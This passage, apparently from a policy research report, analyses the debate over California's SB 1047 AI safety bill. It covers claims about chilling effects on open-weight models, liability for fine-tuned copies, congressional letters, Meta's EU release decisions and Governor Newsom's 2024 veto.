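- Basic safety checks would strengthen the public confidence that AI companies need.

The cost threshold is the best of these five reasons, because a start-up below it would have no compliance costs to avoid by leaving. The comparison with Europe and China is weaker, since a founder who disliked the bill could move to Texas. None of the five addresses the claim about a chilling effect, because a start-up could stay in San Francisco, have no obligations under the bill, and still lose the open models on which it had built its product.

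Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, answered Li in an open letter. He pointed out that the bill required developers only to take reasonable precautions against a few extreme harms, not to predict every use of a model. He also wrote that a company that can spend $100 million on one training run is "not exactly 'little-tech'". This is a fair answer to Li's claim that the bill would punish budding entrepreneurs, but it does not address the small companies that use large models without training them.

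Bengio dealt with open models more directly in his *Fortune* article of 15 August, *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He noted that the bill limited the shutdown duty so that open-source developers could comply. But he accepted that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". He considered this justified because nobody can recall an open model after its release. His example was an open model that people were using on a large scale to generate child pornography, against its developer's terms of use.

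Bengio and Li therefore disagreed partly about values. Both expected the bill to make some open releases harder. Li thought this would damage research, while Bengio thought the public should decide through the legislature which releases were worth the risk.

### Responsibility for modified copies

According to the chilling claim, a developer that publishes a model's weights remains responsible for copies that other people modify, even though it cannot switch them off. To avoid that position, the developer would keep its next model closed, and universities and start-ups would have to do without it.

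The bill's wording changed during the debate, but LegiScan lists no new version between 3 July and 19 August, so Li, the Mozilla group and the four professors were all writing about the July text. That version required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor any derivative would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Foley & Lardner, 2024). Under the June amendments, a fine-tuned copy counted as the original developer's derivative unless someone had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it, almost a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model.

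Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who otherwise defended the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text a language model processes. OpenAI's guidance suggested that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, or one 65-millionth of that amount, were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour.

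If computation rises in proportion to the amount of data, someone could begin to change a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.5 × 10^18 more. Under SB 1047, they would have become responsible for the result only at a threshold 20 million times higher. Almost anyone who removed the safeguards from an open model would have stayed far below that threshold, leaving the original developer responsible for the copy.

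In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and added the condition that fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million before the person doing it becomes a developer. The cost condition made little difference at 2024 prices. The bill's main thresholds suggest that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so fine-tuning that reached the computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would already cost about $30 million. The condition mattered for later years, when computing would be cheaper and the state could lower the computing threshold. It protected small teams from becoming developers but did not reduce the original developer's duties.

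The amendment also created a gap. In the California Legislature's final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded nearly every fine-tuned copy that a hobbyist, student or terrorist could afford to make. The drafters probably did not intend this, since the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. Even under the literal reading, developers would have had to test for the risks of later modification before releasing the original model.

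Other parts of the final text narrowed developers' responsibility by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. In their summary, supporters expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's help. Under that test, the maker of the word processor in Howard's example would clearly not be responsible, but the developer of a model that supplied the missing steps for a biological weapon might be, even if someone else had removed its safeguards first.

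Li was wrong to suggest that developers would be liable for all misuse. But they could have been liable for failing to guard against modifications they should have expected, and after Ng's warning about fine-tuning, they would have found it hard to call the removal of safeguards unexpected.

### Shutting down released models

The fear of a kill switch came from an early draft. In early June, the bill's definition of "full shutdown" covered copies on computers owned by the developer or the operator of a large computing cluster, even if someone else was renting them. A university running an open model on rented machines could reasonably have wondered whether the definition applied to it. The draft exempted models under standard public licences, but the wording was so convoluted that the California Chamber of Commerce called it unnecessarily difficult to interpret.

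In June, seven weeks before Li's article, the committee rewrote the definition so that developers had to be able to shut down derivatives, including unmodified copies, only if they controlled them. The committee's staff wrote that the models people downloaded would "not contain an immutable kill switch". One ambiguity remained, because the June definition also listed "a covered model" without mentioning control. In the final text, this became "a covered model controlled by a developer".

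Li's fear that programs would be deleted had slightly more basis. Under the June text, the Attorney General could ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights after a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. The order would have applied to whoever had broken the law, not everyone with a copy. The final text allows court orders in general and no longer mentions deletion.

This part of Li's claim about a chilling effect was thus mostly wrong when she made it, and entirely wrong by the end of August. But publishing a model would still have been risky for the developer, despite the exception for released models. A company that finds a problem in a closed model can withdraw it within hours. With an open model, it has to make the right decision before release, and that decision would have been judged under the bill.

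### The decision to publish

The final bill kept its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban might have allowed a developer to offer a model through its own website but not to publish the same model's weights. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives real help with a biological weapon once someone has removed its safety training. If the developer offers the model only through its website, it can block suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can't do either if it publishes the weights.

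Opponents accurately described this chilling effect in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*. They accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Supporters wanted that outcome for dangerous models, so the effect counts against the bill only if developers would also hold back models that were safe enough to publish.

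Some of this is reasonable to expect, because a company that publishes weights gives most of the benefit to other people and keeps the legal risk. Even a modest risk may dissuade it from publishing. The bill also directed courts to consider whether a developer's safety protocol was inferior to those of companies with comparably powerful models. Most of those companies could monitor their users, so an open developer might have looked careless by comparison. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, feared in his comment on the veto letter that the reasonable care standard would lead every company to copy the others' safety practices.

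In their summary, the bill's supporters answer that existing negligence law already required reasonable care, so open developers faced some of this risk anyway. That reduces the bill's likely effect, but the state would still have gained penalties, annual audits and a public official with the power to sue. Li, Ng and Howard did not name any planned model that a developer would withhold, and their prediction about developers' behaviour remains a guess, though a plausible one for the largest open models. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, a commentary that dismissed the worry about small companies because "$100 million is real money", still treated the chilling effect on open frontier models as a serious concern.

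### What universities and start-ups would lose

Under SB 1047, no one would have lost access to a model that was already public. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would fall under the bill. The Assembly committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold.

That margin would not have lasted long. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* points out that the resources used to train large models were growing severalfold each year. If they grew fourfold a year, the leading models would have closed a tenfold gap in about 20 months. The article goes too far when it predicts that benign models could not then be released openly. A developer could still publish a large model after testing it and finding the risk reasonable.

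As computing became cheaper, a model of a given size would have fallen below the bill's cost threshold and no longer been covered. The Mozilla group warned of the opposite effect, that start-ups and academic institutions would soon exceed the computing threshold.

So the likely loss was access to some of the largest future models. This would have mattered little for much academic work, since developers could have kept publishing smaller models without any duties under the bill. It would have mattered more to researchers who study the inner workings of the most capable models, because they need the weights, which they can't get through a company's website. Start-ups could often have paid for access to a closed model instead, at a higher cost and with less freedom to adapt it. Li's prediction of a "death knell" for academic AI is much too strong, but a narrower claim about research on the most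 advanced models is reasonable.

### What the amendments changed

| Criticism | Text in June or July 2024 | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models need a kill switch | Control required for derivatives; unclear for the model itself | Control required for both | Met |
| Small teams that fine-tune may become developers | Computing threshold only, adjustable from 2027 | Cost must also exceed $10 million | Met |
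| Honest mistakes may lead to perjury charges | Certification under penalty of perjury | No criminal penalties | Met |
| Developers must guarantee safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Partly met |
| A new regulator has too much discretion | Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, with a new board | Partly met |
| Developers answer for other people's modifications | Yes, below the fine-tuning threshold | Duty of care, with exclusions | Mostly survived |
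| Some open releases become illegal | Ban where the risk is unreasonable | Same ban | Survived |
| The law regulates models instead of their uses | Yes | Yes | Survived |

Legislators also removed the definition of open source that the Mozilla group had found too narrow. Nothing replaced it, so the final bill had no separate rules for open-source developers.

One change to the bill was bad for universities because it weakened CalCompute, the public computing cluster that Mozilla and its partners had praised. In June the bill gave a state department the task of creating the cluster. By the end of August it called only for a consortium to write a plan, and only if the legislature provided the money. Li had asked for more public investment in AI research, and CalCompute was the only part of the bill that offered any.

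Critics considered the remaining problems serious. On 21 August, Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) argued that the bill's basic structure was unchanged and that liability for crimes by third parties would still discourage companies from releasing powerful open models. After the veto, Ng's *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* repeated his objection that the bill regulated technology instead of applications, which no amendment could have resolved without turning SB 1047 into a different law.

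### Financial interests

Each side accused the other of having something to gain. TIME noted that Li's new $1 billion start-up had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's main opponents. LeCun signed the veto letter as a university professor, but he was also the chief AI scientist of Meta, which had more to lose than most developers from limits on open release. Three other signatories worked for Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency business.

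Opponents made similar charges. The article *Block SB 1047* attacked the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, for taking money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A signatory of the veto letter alleged that supporters had set up companies to profit from the law, but did not name any. *Fortune* disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's article, which shows a political rather than a financial connection.

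Such interests are a reason to check people's claims, and many of the claims about SB 1047 can be checked. Li's claim about the kill switch was wrong because of the bill's definition of a full shutdown, regardless of her owning a company. Ng's point about fine-tuning stands because committee staff who favoured the bill saw the same difficulty. Interests matter more when people predict what their own company will do. Meta had a commercial reason to exaggerate how easily a law might stop it from publishing models, and outsiders had no good way to test such a warning.

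Some people supported the bill against their own interests. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reports that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed the bill in September, although most of those companies had opposed or criticised it. The employees wrote that frontier companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Current employees had little to gain financially from taking this position, which makes their judgement more credible. But their statement covers only what large companies could do, and it does not show whether those companies would have kept giving their models away.

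## Letters from members of Congress

California Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives intervened against SB 1047 five times between 7 and 19 August 2024. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose wrote first, and she and Anna Eshoo of Palo Alto sent the last letter. Members of Congress have no vote on state bills. They can try to override a state law with a federal one, but they seldom lobby a governor. Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely contacted the California legislature. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that eight members acknowledged in a joint letter to Newsom that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation.

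Taking Washington's side was also unusual for these members. In their letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) recalled protecting California's privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act from federal preemption. In 2018 Nancy Pelosi had appeared beside Wiener to support his state bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and praised his "great leadership" (Office of Nancy Pelosi, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, 2018).

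### Five interventions in August

Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handles AI legislation. In her letter of 7 August, which the committee's Democrats posted, she made both scientific and economic arguments. On the economic side, she argued that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, and that developers would stop publishing open-weight models if they were liable for misuse. She thought this could hurt American competitiveness. She also repeated the mistaken claim about kill switches that Li had published a day earlier.

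On the science, she argued that AI safety research was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardized tests to confirm whether a model could cause a critical harm. She therefore considered the bill premature and asked the legislature to set it aside for further study. If she was right about the tests, the bill would have been premature even if every company had stayed in California. She did not yet argue that Congress should act instead.

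Ro Khanna, who represented Santa Clara, issued a statement next, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce dates to 13 August. He praised the bill's intention but feared that it would be "punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The bill's cost threshold excluded such businesses, so this is a weak form of the chilling claim unless he meant the loss of open models. The Chamber cited both Khanna and Lofgren when it asked Newsom for a veto.

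On 15 August, before the Assembly had voted, Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna joined Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa in asking Newsom to veto the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes their warning that companies might "simply not release models in California". The same sentence appears in Lofgren's letter of the week before, so the additional signatures added political support for the claim but no new evidence.

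The eight members also called the methods for understanding AI risks immature and complained that the bill neglected existing harms such as deepfakes. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* also quotes their argument that developers could hardly certify what would happen with their products without undermining users' privacy, presumably because a developer would have to watch what people did with its model. This is a real difficulty, though amendments made the same day removed the perjury charges.

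Pelosi, a former speaker of the House, followed on 16 August. In a statement quoted by KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers and intellectual property, and thought the bill would hurt that aim more than help it.

Lofgren and Eshoo's letter of 19 August, to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, is the most careful of the five. They acknowledged that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible. They praised its public reporting, whistleblower protections and plan for CalCompute, all of which later appeared in some form in SB 53. But they still expected the amended bill to push developers towards closed models, which would make it harder for small companies to compete, and feared that open-source development would move to another jurisdiction. They added that the American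 lead over China was "by no means guaranteed", but did not explain how the bill would reduce it.

The members now argued mainly that Congress should regulate frontier AI and California should defer. They wrote that AI crosses borders and that only the federal government can negotiate international rules. This argument is about who should regulate, so it would apply even to a state law that cost companies nothing. It also supports passing a federal law more strongly than it supports having California wait for one.

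### Meta's decision in Europe

Lofgren wrote that the risk of companies leaving or withholding models was "not entirely speculative", because Meta had decided not to release advanced multimodal models in Europe "due to their precautionary rules". In July 2024, Meta said it would release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of open-weight models, but not in the European Union, whose regulatory environment it called unpredictable.

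But the dispute was mainly about privacy. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that Meta's problem was with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, not the AI Act. In May, Meta announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it said it had sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications offering a way to opt out. In June it had to pause training on European data, and privacy regulators then sent it dozens of questions.

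Meta still planned to release the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical privacy law, and to offer a larger text-only model in the EU. A company representative complained that EU regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. Meta therefore seems to have objected more to the regulators' conduct than to the text of the GDPR. heise online's *Meta* left the cause more open, suggesting that the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, might also have played a part.

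Meta kept the restriction in later versions, but it applied only to developers. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no licence for the multimodal models to people who live in the EU or companies based there, but it allows anyone in the EU to use a product that contains them. The *Troubleshooting & FAQ* adds that a company based elsewhere may sell such products in the EU and have its European staff work with the models.

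For Llama 4, released in 2025, Meta gave uncertainty about the AI Act as its reason, according to The Decoder. That fits Lofgren's argument better than the privacy dispute did, because the AI Act, like SB 1047, regulates AI itself. But it happened after her letter, so she could not have relied on it.

Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, eventually reached the EU. It had launched in the United States in 2023, and Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced its arrival in 41 European countries in March 2025, at first only as a text chat in six languages. Meta blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system" for the delay and said it aimed to match the American version over time. McKay, in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, notes that Meta had not trained the assistant on data from EU users. Europeans thus got the product more than a year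 late and with fewer features, which is a real drawback of regulation but a much smaller one than not getting it at all.

### Would developers have treated California the same way?

On population alone, the example supports Lofgren's argument. The EU has about 450 million people and California about 39 million, so a company willing to restrict a model in the EU could presumably afford to do the same in California. But Meta gave Llama away, so excluding European developers probably cost it little revenue. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and would have lost paying customers by restricting them in California, which has many technology companies.

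The GDPR also differs from SB 1047 in limiting how companies use personal data, which affected the material Meta wanted for training. SB 1047 had no such limits, so a developer could have complied without changing its training data.

Meta's complaint about unpredictability is more relevant to SB 1047. No court had interpreted the bill's duties, and cautious lawyers might have advised a company to delay launching even a safe model in California for the first year or two, much as Meta did in the EU.

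Lofgren and Eshoo weakened their own claim about developers not releasing models in California. They argued that the bill would do little to stop weapons because Californians could download open models published in other states. If that is right, Californians could still have obtained open models, although a licence like Meta's could have legally barred companies from using them. The claim would have been stronger for closed models, which developers can block by location, but Lofgren's only example was an open model.

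Meta's licence suggests a way that a state law could drive companies out, though none of these members described it. A start-up in Paris has no licence to build on the multimodal models, while a competitor in New York can build on them and sell the result in Paris. If Meta had written a similar clause for California, start-ups there would have been at a disadvantage in their own state and could have solved the problem by moving their headquarters. Meta had a strong reason not to, because many of the developers it wanted to attract were in California. Still, such a clause would be a more plausible reason for a small company to move than the cost of obeying a law that did not cover it.

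### The replies

Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August and complained that he had first heard of her concerns when her letter arrived. She had written that the bill was moving quickly, and he replied that he had published an outline in September 2023 and that the bill had since passed five committees and a floor vote. On the economy, he repeated his July response to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California.

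On the science, Wiener pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had just issued detailed draft guidance on the misuse of such models. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until standards were completely clear. This is a good answer to the claim that no guidance existed, but the draft did not give developers the standardized tests that Lofgren wanted.

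Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied to Pelosi and the eight members later in August. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, told them that if they thought a state law was inappropriate, they should write a federal one, since Congress could override California. He denied Lofgren's claim that the bill required developers to follow NIST guidance. He also quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies regional economies, who did not expect Silicon Valley to disappear because of "reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". Her opinion is useful on why technology companies stay close together, but it assumes that the burden would be small, which opponents disputed.

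Wiener and Gandhi both relied on the bill's reach over any company doing business in California. That is a strong reply to the claim that companies would relocate, but a weaker one to the claim that they would not release their models, because a company can hold back a single product. Meta, which neither of them mentioned, withheld its multimodal models from European developers while it continued to run Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in the EU.

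### Why the members intervened

Lofgren and Eshoo cited their work on AI in Congress to justify their intervention. The Science Committee had held 15 hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major subject, and both women had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, one of the first federal AI laws. This experience probably explains why they led the effort, but not why they had defended state rules on privacy and air pollution, which also affect companies across the country. On that point, they wrote only that the federal interest is sometimes large enough for a state to defer.

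The interests of their districts probably mattered too. Khanna called himself "the representative from Silicon Valley", and Lofgren, Eshoo and Pelosi represented nearby cities with many AI companies and employees. London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, also asked for more work on the bill, although she had no role in Congress to protect. This explanation fits Peters less well, because he represented San Diego. Voters may have disagreed with their representatives. Gandhi cited a poll in which 77% of likely California voters supported the bill, though such results depend heavily on how pollsters describe a bill.

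The evidence that donations influenced the members is much weaker. Gandhi wrote that their arguments echoed the industry's talking points, but he did not accuse them of acting for money. Lofgren and Eshoo disclosed that their staff consulted companies and venture capitalists, which is enough to explain the similarity. A convincing case would have to show that the signatories received more money from AI companies than California Democrats who stayed silent did.

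Politico reported a theory that Pelosi had a more personal reason for opposing the bill, which was that Wiener was likely to run for her seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Pelosi said her opposition had "nothing to do with elections", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. In November 2025, Christine Pelosi chose to run for the state Senate instead, NOTUS reported. A year later, Wiener won the House seat by defeating Connie Chan, whom Nancy Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

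The endorsement shows that Pelosi preferred another successor in 2026, but it is weak evidence of her motives two years earlier. The quarrel over SB 1047 may have contributed to the endorsement. The theory also doesn't explain the other members' opposition. Lofgren wrote nine days before Pelosi did, and none of the eight had an obvious stake in a San Francisco seat.

### What Congress did afterwards

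On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that the issue belonged at the federal level and that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation then asked Pelosi and other opponents of the bill to pass a federal version of the provisions they had liked. In *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, MacKenzie singles out whistleblower protection as the most urgent.

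These members wanted California to defer to federal safety rules, but Congress has not passed them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a bill before Congress that would displace certain state AI laws. Unions and consumer groups opposed it (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*). State lawmakers also objected, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that a three-year freeze would limit their ability to act while the technology was changing rapidly.

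California's legislature passed state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 in 2026. McNerney, who had written an AI law while serving in Congress, said afterward that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

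## Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, one day before his deadline. His veto message repeats little of the economic case that companies, investors and members of Congress had made in their letters. Most of his objections concern the bill's design, and some would justify a broader law.

### Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce

Newsom first explained his thinking in public on 17 September at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. "I can't solve for everything," he said. He had 38 AI bills on his desk and wanted to deal with present problems without upsetting the state's AI industry, according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024).

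The law firm Covington & Burling quotes Newsom's concern about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He also said the bill could affect the competitiveness of California's AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quotes him telling Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, "I want to maintain our dominance." He added that he felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI.

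In these remarks, Newsom made the claim about a chilling effect and expressed a general worry about the state's lead, but he did not predict that companies would leave. He also insisted that he was undecided, as Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) notes. He had watched two leaders in the field argue about the bill backstage, and he told the Los Angeles Times that with such bills "it depends on who the last person on the call was". That admission gives reason to doubt any account that attributes the veto to a single cause.

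### The reasons in the message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed "stringent standards" on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology and rested on an "empirical trajectory analysis", which seems to mean a study of how AI's capabilities and risks are developing.

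Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He disagreed on this point with OpenAI, Lofgren and Eshoo, who had mainly argued that the state should defer to Washington.

Newsom's veto message contains very little about competitiveness. He wrote that California was home to "32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies", which he credited to the state's universities, workforce and intellectual freedom, not to light regulation. He did not warn that the number would fall, and he said he took seriously his responsibility to regulate the industry. He also mentioned the "potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and hoped to avoid "unnecessarily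 thwarting" the technology's promise, but he gave no example or estimate of the innovation that California would lose. He did not mention start-ups, tax revenue or China.

Newsom's veto message does not claim that companies would leave California, though the bill's opponents had made that claim and some journalists attributed it to him. Tech.co's *AI Safety Bill Blocked by California Governor* reports that Newsom "suggests" the state could see an exodus by the 32 companies. Fear of losing companies may still have influenced him, given what he said at Dreamforce, but the veto message is not evidence that he believed they would leave.

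The veto message also omits the open-source community, which Newsom had given as his main example of a chilling effect twelve days earlier. The omission is surprising because the possible loss of the largest open-weight models was the most plausible of the opponents' economic predictions. The August amendments do not explain it, since legislators had made them before he gave that example.

### Did he want a lighter bill or a broader one?

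If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is to cover the dangerous small ones too, by lowering the threshold or testing what each model can do. Both changes would extend the law to start-ups, which the threshold was meant to protect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, made this point on his blog, thezvi. Newsom had worried about a chilling effect on what Mowshowitz called "the little guy", but now complained that the bill did not cover the little guy. Mowshowitz did not believe a lower threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign.

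He is right that the two worries conflict, but he slightly overstates how much. The reported remark at Dreamforce was about the open-source community, which depends on large companies such as Meta as well as small ones.

A more consistent version of Newsom's argument is that the law should regulate risky uses, whatever the size of the model, and leave ordinary uses alone. A news report that Mowshowitz quotes gives the example of small models that help run electrical grids or handle medical records, while large ones sometimes do customer service. Under such a law, a small company that sold software to hospitals might have new duties, and OpenAI might have fewer.

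Regulating uses makes sense for harms that depend on where a company deploys AI, such as a wrong diagnosis in a hospital, but much less sense for the disasters that SB 1047 addressed. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot, even if most customers use the same model to answer emails. Newsom's complaint about "basic functions" also describes the bill poorly because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, SB 1047 did not restrict functions. It dealt only with whether a model was safe enough to release. The annual audits would have continued after release, but they did not depend on what customers did with the model either.

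Rules on uses could also cost the industry more than SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that one of Newsom's own executive orders already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Ball feared other governments were heading in the same direction, and called it "no way to run a civilized economy". Only a handful of developers would have borne the direct costs of SB 1047, whereas a law on uses could reach any business that deploys AI in a sensitive setting. Anyone mainly worried about competitiveness should probably prefer SB 1047.

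Newsom's case for more adaptable rules was stronger, because equally capable models would have fallen outside the law as computing became cheaper and their cost dropped below the bill's threshold. But fixing this would have required giving the regulator more discretion, and Andreessen Horowitz and the Mozilla group had objected that the regulator already had too much.

Newsom's demand for evidence fits better with a lighter bill, or with waiting a year. The lack of evidence was also a common complaint among opponents, including Lofgren. But Newsom applied the standard unevenly, asking for empirical evidence about the risks while offering none that the bill would curtail innovation.

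Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, even though it also relies on size thresholds and does not distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses. This is the best evidence of how much the size threshold mattered to him, and it suggests that those features did not decide his 2024 veto. By the time he signed SB 53, he had the expert report he had asked for, which may have persuaded him that a size threshold was acceptable. But SB 53 is also a much milder law, and that probably explains his change of position better than anything he wrote about thresholds.

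### Where "32 of 50" comes from

Newsom gave no source for his figure, but the bill's sponsors named one on the day of the veto. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action referred to "32 of the Forbes top 50 AI companies". Forbes' *The AI 50 2024* (2024), published that April, lists each company's headquarters. It places 32 in California, 21 of them in San Francisco, seven elsewhere in the United States and 11 abroad. Encina had also counted 32 in California in August.

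Forbes chose the privately held companies it found most promising from about 1,900 submissions. Google, Meta and Nvidia were not eligible because they are publicly traded, and no company based in China made the list. California had almost two-thirds of the private companies Forbes chose, but the phrase "the world's 50 leading AI companies" overstates what the list covered.

The list is also a poor guide to who would have had to comply with SB 1047. It includes companies that make transcription tools, photo editors and video game software. Of the 32 in California, 12 had raised less than $100 million in total, which would not have paid for a covered model's computing power. The number is a measure of the state's AI business, most of which would probably have had no duties under the bill.

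Before the summer of 2024, the state had used a higher number, 35 of the top 50. It appeared in the State of California's *Executive order* of September 2023, and the governor's office repeated it in *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024), seven weeks after Forbes published its new list. Nancy Pelosi's number probably differed from Newsom's because she relied on these earlier announcements.

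The older figure may have come from Forbes's 2023 list, although the order cites no source. Data Phoenix's *AI companies driving innovation* (2023) reports that Forbes considered companies outside North America for the first time that year, which would fit the order's reference to the "world's" top 50. If so, the drop from 35 to 32 does not mean that three companies left California, because Forbes makes a new selection every year and had more than twice as many submissions to choose from in 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *ICYMI* (2025) still used the figure of 32 in March 2025, almost a year after Forbes had compiled the list, so the unchanged figure does not show that no companies left in the meantime.

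### How each side explained the veto

Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill for contradictory reasons. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarised the veto message as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". JURIST's neutral account, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), also reports in consecutive sentences that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad" and "overly sweeping".

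Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped write it. That is a weak answer, since experts can agree that a risk is serious without having measured it. He made a stronger complaint about timing, saying he would have welcomed the governor's input while legislators could still change the text. If Newsom had wanted a lower threshold or a test based on how models are used, his office could have asked for one before the final votes in late August.

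Many supporters blamed lobbying. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, said in Wiener's release that the veto showed the power of the "deep pocketed tech industry". Some circumstantial evidence supports this. The Los Angeles Times reports that Benioff is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, and that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall election. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though that sum also covered dozens of other policies.

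But Newsom did not always side with the industry. The same year, he signed a bill to limit "addictive feeds" for children, which two technology trade groups opposed. In 2022 he had signed a law on children's online privacy, and one of those groups, NetChoice, sued to block it. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom wants to be at the forefront of technology and believes that even smart regulations get in the way. Her explanation fits his remarks at Dreamforce and does not assume that he acted for money. It is also consistent with Mowshowitz's suggestion that Newsom may have sincerely believed the bill would harm innovation.

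Opponents welcomed the veto and repeated their predictions about the bill. In *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, said that California had avoided "a potentially devastating blow to its tech sector". CalChamber (2024) said the bill would have put the state's place as a global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, spoke of a "chilling effect" on the development and deployment of AI (SVLG). These statements explain why the groups supported the veto, but not why Newsom issued it. Castro's claim that the proposed safety measures lacked an evidence-based foundation was the closest to Newsom's veto message.

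### What Newsom promised instead

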